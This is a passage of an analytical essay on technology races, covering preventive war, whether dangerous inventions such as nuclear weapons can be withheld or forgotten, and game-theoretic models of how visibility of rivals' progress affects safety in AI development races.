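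A preventive attack can easily hit a country that isn't building a bomb. Suppose, for illustration, that the rival's bomb would do the stronger country ten times as much harm as a war to prevent it. On a narrow calculation, attacking is worthwhile if there is more than a 10% chance that the rival is building one. A government that attacked whenever the chance was just above 10% would be wrong about nine times out of ten.

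Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit countries that are not arming. An effective threat of attack deters most countries from building the weapon, so more of the countries that still look suspicious are innocent. In a model by Bas and Coe that Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise, the attacker's estimate of how soon the rival will finish predicts war better than the fact that the rival is arming.

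Iraq experienced two such attacks. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, because the Israeli government believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq then began a larger and more secret effort to enrich uranium. Historians disagree about how committed Iraq was to a bomb before the attack, so the attack may have delayed an Iraqi bomb or provoked a more serious attempt to build one.

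After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme was much bigger than Western intelligence had realised. That failure made officials more inclined to believe in 2002 that Iraq was hiding weapons again. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991, and they found no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons.

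Debs and Monteiro use the 2003 invasion of Iraq as their main example. Saddam Hussein had let some doubt remain about his weapons, partly to deter Iran. Khrushchev had bluffed similarly, but the Soviet Union was strong enough that the United States responded by building more missiles. A weaker country that pretends to have dangerous weapons, or does not clearly show that it has given them up, takes a much greater risk.

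### What a list of cases can support

These cases, together with the two American debates about Soviet nuclear weapons, give seven examples of a government that feared a rival's programme.

| Fear | What the rival was doing |
| --- | --- |
| German atomic bomb, 1942–44 | Modest research |
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1945–49 | Crash programme, faster than most Americans expected |
| Soviet hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Developing one |
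| Soviet bombers, mid-1950s | Building far fewer than predicted |
| Soviet ICBMs, 1957–61 | Building far fewer than predicted, while developing a better missile |
| American biological weapons, after 1969 | Had stopped |
| Iraqi nuclear weapons, 2002–03 | Had stopped |

In five of the seven cases, the fear was wrong or greatly exaggerated. Intelligent people with access to secrets have therefore made this mistake more than once, but we can't tell from these cases how often they make it. Even if the cases were independent and chosen at random, the true share of exaggerated fears could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 96%.

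The seven cases were also not chosen at random. Writers are more likely to remember a striking mistake like the missile gap than a correct forecast of a rival's new tank. Five of the seven come from one rivalry, between the United States and the Soviet Union. Someone collecting missed races instead could start with the Soviet biological programme, South Africa's bombs and Iraq before 1991, and would draw the opposite lesson.

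How these beliefs formed is more useful to know than the count. Several of the exaggerated fears, including Arthur Compton's warning about German bombs, began with what the rival could do. CIA analysts calculated that one large Soviet factory could have made 200 to 300 ICBMs by mid-1961. Compton and the analysts judged the rival's ability reasonably, but they had little evidence of what it had decided to do. Satellite pictures, captured documents and inspections later showed that the rival had chosen something else.

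Failing to find a weapons programme is stronger evidence against its existence when the weapon requires large, visible facilities. An atomic bomb in the 1940s needed enormous factories, and an early ICBM needed a railway line and a large launch site, so a thorough search that found no such sites was strong evidence that the rival was not building many of these weapons. But a biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant, so the West could have searched the Soviet Union for years without learning what was going on inside the buildings.

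The critics' rule that nobody should race without high confidence that the rival is racing is therefore too strict. Under that rule, the Allies would not have started on a bomb in 1941, although they had good reason to. The rule works better for deciding whether to continue. A government can start work while it is unsure, spend seriously on finding out what the rival is doing, and decide in advance what evidence would make it slow down. The United States did find out about Soviet missiles, but it then built hundreds more of its own.

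## Can a dangerous invention be withheld, or undone once made?

Even if no rival is racing now, somebody may build the technology later. The Pandora's box problem consists of two claims. The first is that someone will make a dangerous invention whatever we do, as Edward Teller argued about the hydrogen bomb. The second is that nobody can unmake it afterwards.

People have held back some valuable technologies for decades, and a delay that long can change who builds the technology and what defences exist by then. Undoing an invention is harder. Governments can dismantle weapons, and the skill needed to make them fades, but after one successful demonstration everybody knows it can be done.

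### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom puts down to luck. He writes that "We can invent but we cannot un-invent", so a black ball could not be put back once drawn.

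Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. He thinks the secret would have come out before long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, Szilard would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea. If the government had banned nuclear physics, physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked out the secret. Scientists abroad would also have discovered it for themselves.

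How well people can withhold an invention depends a great deal on what a builder needs besides the idea. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Governments could therefore restrict the material even after the idea was public, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) generalizes the claim that inventions are inevitable. His "technological completion conjecture" is that if scientific and technological efforts "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He reasons that general progress makes neglected technologies easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough.

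The conjecture applies as long as research in general continues, so banning one weapon would not stop it from applying. Only an end to nearly all invention would, and Bostrom thinks that would be unrealistic and a catastrophe in itself. But the conjecture could still be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve, however long people tried. Or people might never develop some feasible technology, even though other research continued. Anyone who hopes to withhold a dangerous invention for ever is relying on that last possibility.

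The conjecture gives the race objection little support, because it includes no dates. A technology that arrives after eighty years of restraint fits it as well as one that arrives next year. The conjecture also does not specify who will build the technology or whether anyone will use it. Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, and points out that this makes sense even if every possible technology will eventually arrive.

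### Technologies that people held back

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, covers cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it because of concerns about harm that would mostly fall on others. The group has investigated three such cases. The estimates in the table come from its *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

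| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments it would need |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, accidents and local opposition that grew into national movements |
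| Challenge trials (infecting volunteers to test a vaccine) for covid-19 | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives | Ethics boards |

These figures are rough, and some of this restraint was probably a mistake. The cases still show that large benefits do not guarantee that anyone will pursue a technology. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes much of this restraint to social norms, especially when regulators enforce them. Regulators are also cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something useful.

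Limiting the use of a technology can also slow its development. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and public opposition began to slow construction around 1970. Companies then had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply and safely.

A small group can sometimes hold back a field, but its restraint can end quickly. Research on geoengineering was taboo among climate scientists until the editor of a major climate journal broke with this in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.

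AI Impacts mainly doubts whether anyone could have captured the value in its cases. Faster vaccine trials might have saved the world trillions of dollars, but the companies would have earned only a little of that. The cases also lack a dangerous rival. Italy banned nuclear power while France built many reactors, and this did not put Italy at France's mercy. The cases are therefore better evidence that people can forgo a profit than that a government can forgo a weapon it fears an enemy will build.

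Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, has a longer list. One item, genetically modifying people, is closer to a contest between countries because it might make a country more competitive. Hardly anyone pursues it, even though countries have not explicitly coordinated to hold back, and a scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. Grace also includes nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but wonders whether they just aren't very useful. A list like this will miss secret programmes. Most outsiders in 1980 would have thought the Soviet Union was holding back from biological weapons, when it was secretly developing them.

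Some useful inventions go undeveloped for years even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

AI looks harder to hold back than any of AI Impacts' three cases. Many researchers have already built careers on it, and companies can expect to keep more of the profit. Inspectors would soon recognise a nuclear plant under construction, but they might struggle to tell a data centre training a new model from one updating a search engine. Partial success also might not be enough, because a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone, whereas halving the number of nuclear plants roughly halves the waste.

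### "If we don't, someone else will"

People who work on dangerous technologies often say that if they stopped, somebody else would do the same work. Bostrom replies that a developer usually has some effect on when the technology arrives, and that if the work made no difference to the date, it would be a waste of effort and the developer should stop. This doesn't always hold, because a company might make no difference to the date and still profit from owning the result. But the company would then be defending its profits, and could not say that it had to build the technology to prevent something worse.

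The argument that someone else will build a dangerous technology anyway is most convincing when many people could build it. Suppose, for illustration, that each of twenty laboratories has an independent 10% chance of building it. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%, and if one laboratory drops out, it falls only to about 86%. With two laboratories, one dropping out lowers the chance from 19% to 10%. Bostrom describes a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse". If enough well-meaning people can each release a dangerous secret, one of them will probably misjudge the risk and release it, even if all the others hold back.

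Refusing to build a dangerous technology makes no difference only if others are able and determined to build it, would finish at about the same time, would be just as careful, and would not respond to anyone's example. This may be nearly true for an engineer who turns down a job at a large laboratory, but it is usually not true for a government with one of the world's two advanced programmes.

Even a short delay can reduce the risk of disaster. If a technology carries a 1% risk of disaster each month until defences are ready, delaying it by a month avoids about one percentage point of risk, provided the delay does not also hold up the defences. If researchers can't develop defences until they have the technology to study, a delay may postpone both and leave the total risk unchanged.

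It also matters who builds the technology first, and the argument is hardest to answer on this point. If a careful developer stops and a careless one takes its place, the world may be worse off. Grace replies that people who talk about what "we" should do tend to think only of their own country. If the United States would restrict AI were it not afraid of China, then China could propose that both slow down, and the United States would accept. That is a good reason to talk to China, but the United States would still have to decide what to do if China refused.

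Grace also questions whether the other side would want to build the technology at all. In her illustrative game, building costs a side 1 point, and a side that builds alone takes 10 points from the other. If either side builds, there is some chance of a catastrophe that costs each of them 10 points instead. These are the expected results for one side when that chance is 50%:

| | Other side builds | Other side holds back |
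| --- | --- | --- |
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each side does best to copy the other. With the same payoffs, a side should always build if the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, and never build if it is above 90%, even when the other side is building. Grace made up the payoffs, so the percentages mean little in themselves. But the example shows that "someone else will build it" is a reason to build only if winning would still be worth something.

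In the middle range, the example each side sets matters. Stalin would probably have ignored an American example of restraint over the hydrogen bomb, but countries sometimes copy each other's caution. Grace notes that countries with quite different cultures have reached similar rules for many of the technologies on her list. Countries also copy each other's decisions to build. Britain's first atomic test in 1952 weakened the belief in France that only a superpower could manage a bomb, and in 1954 the French government committed to developing one.

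### Can people forget how to build a bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that some of the knowledge needed to build nuclear weapons can be lost. This challenges the usual view that an invention cannot be undone because knowledge lasts. Explicit knowledge, such as an equation or a diagram, can survive in a library. Tacit knowledge is skill that nobody has fully written down, like the ability to ride a bicycle, and people learn it through practice or from someone who already has it. If weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, their skill would die with them, and a later generation would have to reinvent much of the bomb.

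MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* describes how badly the first bomb designers underestimated the job. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that three experienced physicists and a similar number of younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for Los Alamos had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of the extra work was practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and finding crucibles that could hold molten plutonium.

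Countries that tried to copy the American design had similar trouble. The Soviet team had Klaus Fuchs's detailed description, but its leader, Yulii Khariton, said they still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Britain took five years to make its own bomb, even though more than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. The British could not cast the explosive parts accurately and filled the gaps with adhesive tape. American officials said that China gave Pakistan a complete bomb design, which Pakistan took several years to master.

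MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines but said these could not replace judgement. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the actual yield was within 25% of it. In their 1995 newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi put the number of fully experienced American designers at no more than a few dozen.

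Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Nearly every country that built a bomb also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, so nobody can tell how much of each country's development time was spent on design. The designers had a reason to stress judgement and testing, because governments were considering a ban on nuclear tests, but the few designers who supported a ban also thought unwritten skill mattered.

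MacKenzie accepts that a country could get some of the skill elsewhere. Engineers learn to handle nuclear materials in the power industry, and makers of anti-tank weapons learn to shape explosions. A crude bomb might also need much less skill than the sophisticated weapons that most of the designers had worked on. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an American experiment in the 1960s in which three young physicists were asked to produce a credible bomb design using only unclassified information. They succeeded, though they never had to build the bomb.

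Lost skill would therefore slow a country that wanted to rebuild its weapons, but probably not stop it. MacKenzie compares the effect to friction. After a long break, perhaps two generations, even a country with complete records would have to work hard to make a new arsenal, which would give other countries more time to notice and respond. But some supporters of disarmament expect countries to deter each other with their ability to rebuild, and that ability would fade. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back in the Bottle* quotes Christopher Ford's warning that a former nuclear power could find it "terribly hard to re-learn" weapons design. A country that secretly kept its designers in practice would then have an advantage.

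Countries can also give up a technology while still knowing how to make it, as South Africa did when it dismantled its bombs. Common Dreams' *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons* points out that Teller once wanted to dig seaports with hydrogen bombs. The idea is still documented, but nobody acts on it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes lasting disarmament as taking apart a whole system, including materials, skills, institutions and the meaning people attach to the weapons. That would be much harder than abandoning Teller's plan, because governments still believe that nuclear weapons protect them.

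### One demonstration is enough

Skill can fade, but the knowledge that something is possible almost certainly won't. MacKenzie compares this knowledge to what a child learns from seeing an older sibling ride a bicycle. The child doesn't learn how to ride, but does learn that riding is possible, and so keeps trying after falling off.

Before 1945, the German and Soviet governments were not convinced that a bomb was feasible enough to justify spending on the American scale. The test in New Mexico and the bombing of Japan removed that doubt for every government. The Soviets also learned that plutonium worked, so at first they could concentrate on it and develop uranium separation more slowly. China's test in 1964 showed developing countries that a bomb did not require an advanced industrial economy.

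Demonstrating a technology shows rivals that it can be built, even if the developer keeps its method secret. Rivals no longer have to wonder whether they are wasting their money. Developers can easily overlook this risk when deciding whether to test or announce something, because a demonstration need not reveal any technical details.

### Copying a trained AI model

MacKenzie wrote in 1996 that unwritten skill was a major barrier to putting human knowledge into intelligent machines. Modern AI gets around part of that barrier, because a trained model can do things that nobody knows how to write down as instructions. The model is a file of numbers, which anyone with access can copy exactly. Pakistan spent years learning to use a bomb design, whereas someone who obtains a model needs enough computer chips to run it and far less skill than its developers needed to train it.

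The release or theft of a model is very hard to undo because the developer can delete its own copy but can't find and delete all the others. Unlike a stolen bomb, which can explode only once, a copied model can be run as often as people like and copied again.

Making the next model, however, takes large numbers of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity, and engineers who have learned from failed attempts. AI Impacts expects the history of nuclear power to be a better guide to AI if powerful systems need large facilities and equipment that is easy to track. A government therefore has a much better chance of withholding a dangerous model before anyone trains it than after its file has spread.

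Even the protection that comes from needing skilled people may weaken. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras for its bomb programme in the 1980s, but it lacked people who could use them well. A copied AI model that could do AI research would supply some of the expertise that those who copied it lacked.

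## Is a race safer when rivals know each other's progress?

A developer that goes ahead with a dangerous technology must still decide whether to let rivals see its progress. A rival may hurry because it learns that it is behind, or because it can't see the developer's progress and assumes the worst. Researchers have studied this with formal models in which competitors trade safety against speed and have varying amounts of information about each other.

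In the models, secrecy is not always safer. Openness does the most harm when it shows rivals that they are almost level in a race that a small lead would decide. It tends to help when luck matters a lot. The case for openness is stronger in some newer models where rivals can see each other slow down, because each side can make its own restraint depend on the other's.

All of these models concern secrecy about progress. In them, nobody learns how to build the technology from what a rival reveals, and everybody already knows who is in the race.

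### The basic model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The same mathematics could apply to other technologies.

- Each team has a capability, a number that chance picks from between 0 and µ. Every value is equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
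- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's safety level is also the probability that its project succeeds. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

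The capability range µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If the range is 3, a much more skilled team wins whatever its rival does, but if the range is 0.4, the weakest possible team can beat the strongest by being reckless.

Armstrong and colleagues compare races in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everybody's. For each case, they find the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

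When neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose the same safety level, s, and each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally safe rival. But in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, its project is now slightly more likely to end in disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(2e).

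When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team has little chance of winning unless it takes risks, but a strong team can be careful and still have a good chance. A team with capability c chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e).

When every team's capability is public, the leader cares only about how close the other team is. If the leader is ahead by d and chooses safety s, the other team would have to cut its own safety below s − d to overtake it, so winning would be worth less than s − d. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile if s is at most d/e, so the leader sets s to d/e. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster. With the same lead and enmity of 0.5, it accepts a 40% chance.

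Safety can't exceed 1 in any of these cases. Averaging over all the capabilities the two teams might have gives the overall risk of disaster:

| What teams know | Risk when µ is small | Risk when µ is large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 1 − µ/(2e), if µ < 2e | 0 |
| Only their own | 1 − 2µ/(3(1 + e)), if µ < 1 + e | (1 + e)²/(3µ²) |
| Everybody's | 1 − µ/(3e), if µ < e | e/µ − e²/(3µ²) |

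For enmity 1 and range 3, the risk with private knowledge is 2²/(3 × 3²) = 4/27, or about 15%. With public knowledge it is 1/3 − 1/27 = 8/27, or about 30%. Other settings give a different order:

| Enmity | Capability range | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | All public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 80% | 87% | 87% |
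| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 82% | 73% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this condition, because groups knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. But ignorance is not much use as a policy, because a developer learns how capable it is by doing the work. The practical choice is between private and public knowledge, and which is safer depends on the settings.

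### Why the ranking flips

When skill matters a lot, private knowledge is safer. For example, with enmity 1 and range 3, only teams with a capability below 2 cut corners. The more capable team wins, so the race is dangerous only if both teams are below 2, which has a probability of (2/3)², or 44%. With public knowledge, the race is dangerous whenever the teams are within 1 of each other, however capable they are. The probability of that is 56%, and the average risk in those cases is also higher.

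The difference grows as skill matters more. If the range is 30 instead of 3, the risk is about 0.15% with private knowledge and 3.3% with public knowledge. This is because the chance that both teams are weak shrinks with the square of the range, while the chance that they are close shrinks only in proportion to the range.

When skill matters little, teams cut corners whether or not they know each other's progress, and the level of enmity determines which condition is more dangerous. A leader that can see its rival chooses a safety level of d/e, where d is its lead in capability and e is enmity, so halving enmity doubles its safety. A team that knows only its own capability, c, chooses c/(1 + e), and halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises that by only a third. With a capability range of 0.4, the same change lowers the risk from 87% to 73% when knowledge is public, but only to 82% when it is private.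 Lower enmity helps more with public knowledge because a team that can see it is beaten, and doesn't much mind who wins, has a reason to let the leader finish carefully, while a team that can't see its rival doesn't know when it could relax.

At enmity 0.5, the two conditions are equally dangerous when the range is about 1.67. Below that, publicity is safer.

The number of teams matters as well. For n teams, the formulas are:

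- With nobody's capability known, the risk is 1 − µ/(en), falling to 0 once µ reaches en.
- With only their own known, let k = en − e + 1. The risk is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) while µ is below k, and kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) above that.
- With everything public, the risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) while µ is below e. Above that, add (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

Extra teams make a race more dangerous when rivals know each other's progress, because someone is more likely to be close behind the leader. With enmity 0.5 and range 6, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 8% to 19%. With private knowledge, where each team knows only its own progress, the risk falls from 2.1% to 0.5%, because it is very unlikely that all five teams are weak. Extra teams lower the risk only when skill matters a lot. At range 1, where it matters less, going from two teams to five raises the risk with private knowledge from 56% to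 72%.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when skill and enmity are both low, and keeping it secret otherwise. They add in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. This is a major caveat, because their main suggestions for reducing enmity include building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams.

### Adding luck

In the basic model, the team with the higher score always wins, but real research is less predictable. In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager give the example of Soviet scientists who understood graphite's value for reactors early but did not apply the discovery to their own programme. Leading AI laboratories have also published their results while investing in safety, which the 2013 model does not easily explain if they were in a close and bitter race.

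Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore add decisiveness, which measures how strongly a small advantage in performance raises the chance of winning. If decisiveness is m, a state that leads by d in performance wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × d)). A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 95% chance when it is 6. At 0, the chance is 50% whatever the lead. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one.

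Luck makes the greatest difference to rivals that know they are equally capable. In the 2013 model, two such rivals drop every precaution, because the slightest edge wins. When luck also affects who wins, skipping precautions improves a rival's chances less. The equations then imply that each chooses a safety level of 2/(m × e), up to a maximum of 1, where m is decisiveness and e is enmity. At enmity 0.9, safety is 0.11 when decisiveness is 20, 0.37 when it is 6 and 0.74 when it is 3.

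When capabilities are revealed, rivals that are far apart compete less and rivals that are close compete harder. The second effect is larger only when decisiveness is high. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with range 1.44 and enmity 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge below a decisiveness of about 6 and riskier above it. States with private knowledge respond more slowly to luck, because each has to prepare for many possible gaps in capability rather than one it can see.

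Even above 6, publicity may not add much risk in this example. With no luck, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49% under both conditions. A wider capability range would make publicity look worse.

The result about complete ignorance still holds when luck is added. A race in which states don't know their own capabilities is always at least as safe as one in which each knows only its own. A state that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, but a state that is as likely to be ahead as behind can't tell whether recklessness would help it, and it knows its rival can't tell either.

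Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, both sides take fewer precautions, much as countries underinvest in clean air when their neighbors share the benefits. When neither state knows its own capability or its rival's, enmity is 0.9, and the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, each state's safety level can fall by 45%.

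They conclude that openness about capabilities is better early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and that privacy is better near the end. This advice is sensible if governments can tell which stage they are in. But decisiveness is hard to measure, and a government that believes exaggerated claims about rapid progress will act as though decisiveness were high. The summary warns against relying too heavily on any one model, including this one.

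### Do the historical cases fit?

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress private | Low risk: South Africa's atomic bombs | High risk: the missile race of the 1950s |
| Progress public | High risk: the space race | Low risk: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The missile race fits the model only loosely. The United States built quickly while it thought it was behind, as the model predicts, but it kept building after it learned otherwise. It was also mostly adding to its stock of missiles, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues say their model is about races for a new technology that is dangerous to develop.

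South Africa is an odd example of a small gap, because the superpowers were far ahead of it and its neighbours were far behind. The absence of a race there is weak evidence of how secrecy affects rivals who are nearly equal.

The space race is a better match on timing. The United States gave its satellite programme more urgency after Sputnik and launched a satellite four months later. But the model predicts less safety, which is different from more effort. As evidence of danger, Emery-Xu and colleagues mention the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, long after the race to the Moon.

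Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries promise not to build nuclear weapons in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that these countries hold back because everybody can see how far behind they are. They may also hold back because of the treaty's benefits and the threat of punishment, neither of which is in the paper's model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as their main example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 the range was much narrower. Emery-Xu and colleagues see less concern for safety after that, citing the fear of igniting the atmosphere as evidence, but the physicists had already investigated that danger. The open publication of research in 1939, which Leo Szilard had fought, was not a sign of caution either.

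The four cases illustrate the model, but they are poor evidence that it is right. A proper test would need to measure how careful each side was before and after it learned about its rival.

### Rivals that are behind but not beaten

When one rival is far ahead, making progress public makes the race safer only if the one behind gives up. In the 2013 model and its extension, a laggard can be very reckless without affecting the result. When luck plays no part, the laggard's safety level is 1 − e times the leader's, where e is enmity, so at an enmity of 0.9 it is a tenth of the leader's. This recklessness does no harm as long as the laggard loses and only the winner ever uses the technology.

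In the preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study what happens when a laggard can act first. In their model, two states each have one of three levels of knowledge, and each can see the other's level. In every period, a state can deploy the technology, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait for a chance to learn more. A state that reaches the top level can deploy with no risk of disaster.

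A gap between the leader and the laggard makes this race safer if enmity is moderate or the laggard is too weak to win even by taking risks. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, a gap makes the race more dangerous until the laggard catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner near the end of a race. A runner who is level with the leader can win honestly, one who is far behind gives up, and one in between might win, but only by cheating.

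Telling a bitter rival that it is somewhat behind could provoke it into taking the risks the leader wants to avoid, which goes against the simple advice to reveal large leads. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives this worry some support, since its players took more risks after falling behind, and a taste for risk alone did not explain their choices.

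Sharing safety methods can backfire in the draft model as well. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state leads. If the most powerful version each state can deploy has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster, both states deploy it. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard can wait. Above 20%, the leader can wait too. A safety improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make an eventual disaster more likely, because it would tempt both states to deploy. Larger improvements would still help. These figures describe the safest equilibrium at each level of risk, so real states might do worse.

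### When rivals can see each other slow down

The best reason for openness may be that it lets each side respond to a rival's restraint, which the models so far leave out. In the 2013 model and its extension, each side chooses its safety level only once, so information can only affect how much safety it gives up for speed.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that respond to each other. Both advance at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. Only development is dangerous, so once both have stopped, they can safely keep earning profits from what they have built. When the danger is high enough, each firm would rather stop if the other did.

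If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point in every equilibrium. A firm is willing to stop first because its rival will notice and have no reason to continue. If the rival finds out only after a delay, the firm that stops falls behind while the danger continues. Beyond a certain delay, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium, though not the only one.

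Stopping first can be worthwhile even if the rival is slow to notice. In one example, racing causes a disaster after one unit of time on average, yet a firm still gains by stopping first if the rival takes less than 15 units on average to notice. A shared, safe stop is worth about eight and a half times as much as an endless race, so even a 6% chance that the rival notices before a disaster is enough to justify stopping. But this assumes that both firms know the danger and agree about it. A firm that thought the risk was much smaller might see no reason to stop.

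Distrust complicates this. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is the kind of firm that would ever stop. With the same settings, the effect of faster news is uneven:

| Average delay before a firm notices that its rival has stopped | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 3 units | Both firms can stop together on an agreed date, but they may also race |
| 1 unit | Both firms race until disaster |
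| 0.5 units | Stopping first becomes worthwhile |

With a delay of one unit, each firm loses little enough by racing that it keeps going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. This is a real argument against half-measures, but it applies only to very suspicious rivals. With these settings, the problem disappears once each firm thinks there is more than about a 12% chance that the other would stop.

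*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies pacing, which is less demanding than stopping forever. In its model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and there is a risk of disaster only while the more advanced firm is ahead of that research. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

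They then suppose that firms can see only the models their rivals have deployed, not the ones still inside the company. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rivals notice. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, then after a year of hidden racing, a rival would need half a year at top speed to catch up, even if it could stop the cheat from going any further. The longer it takes rivals to notice, the more tempting it is to cheat.

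Their formula shows that firms can tolerate a longer delay when the danger is greater. Suppose the risk of disaster is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety research, and take the other settings from one of their examples. If the risk is below 0.5 per unit of time, the firms can't sustain pacing even with the shortest delay. At 0.6 they can sustain it if the delay is under about 0.09 units, and at 0.9 if it is under about 0.61. At 1 or more, they can sustain it with any delay, because racing is no longer worth it even for a firm that nobody is watching.

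Visibility therefore matters most when the danger is moderate. Firms in that position could benefit from letting outsiders report on their internal progress. But in this version of the model, both firms racing is an equilibrium however short the delay. Seeing each other's progress makes it possible for firms to hold back together, but they need some other reason to start doing so.

These results are consistent with the 2013 model. A close race can become more frantic when developers know how capable their rivals are, but restraint can become possible when they know whether those rivals are slowing down. An announcement that a rival is pausing would tell them more about this than a list of its test scores would. In practice, it is hard to reveal a rival's conduct without revealing its capability, since an inspector who can confirm that a laboratory has slowed down will usually learn how far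 it has got.

### What the models leave out

Developers in these models do not choose what to reveal, whereas *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) treats disclosure as a choice. Ding notes that earlier work, including a 2026 model by Biais, Landier and Vives, takes as given any gaps in what rivals can observe. A real developer might announce a large lead to discourage its rivals and hide a narrow one. Rivals would then learn something from its silence, so hiding progress would protect the developer less than the private-knowledge condition suggests.

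These models also leave out theft. A rival that learns who is ahead also learns whom to spy on. The Soviet Union got a bomb design by spying, an advantage it could not have gained by changing how cautious it was. If openness about progress makes theft easier, these models understate its drawbacks, though hiding progress helps little if thieves already know where to look.

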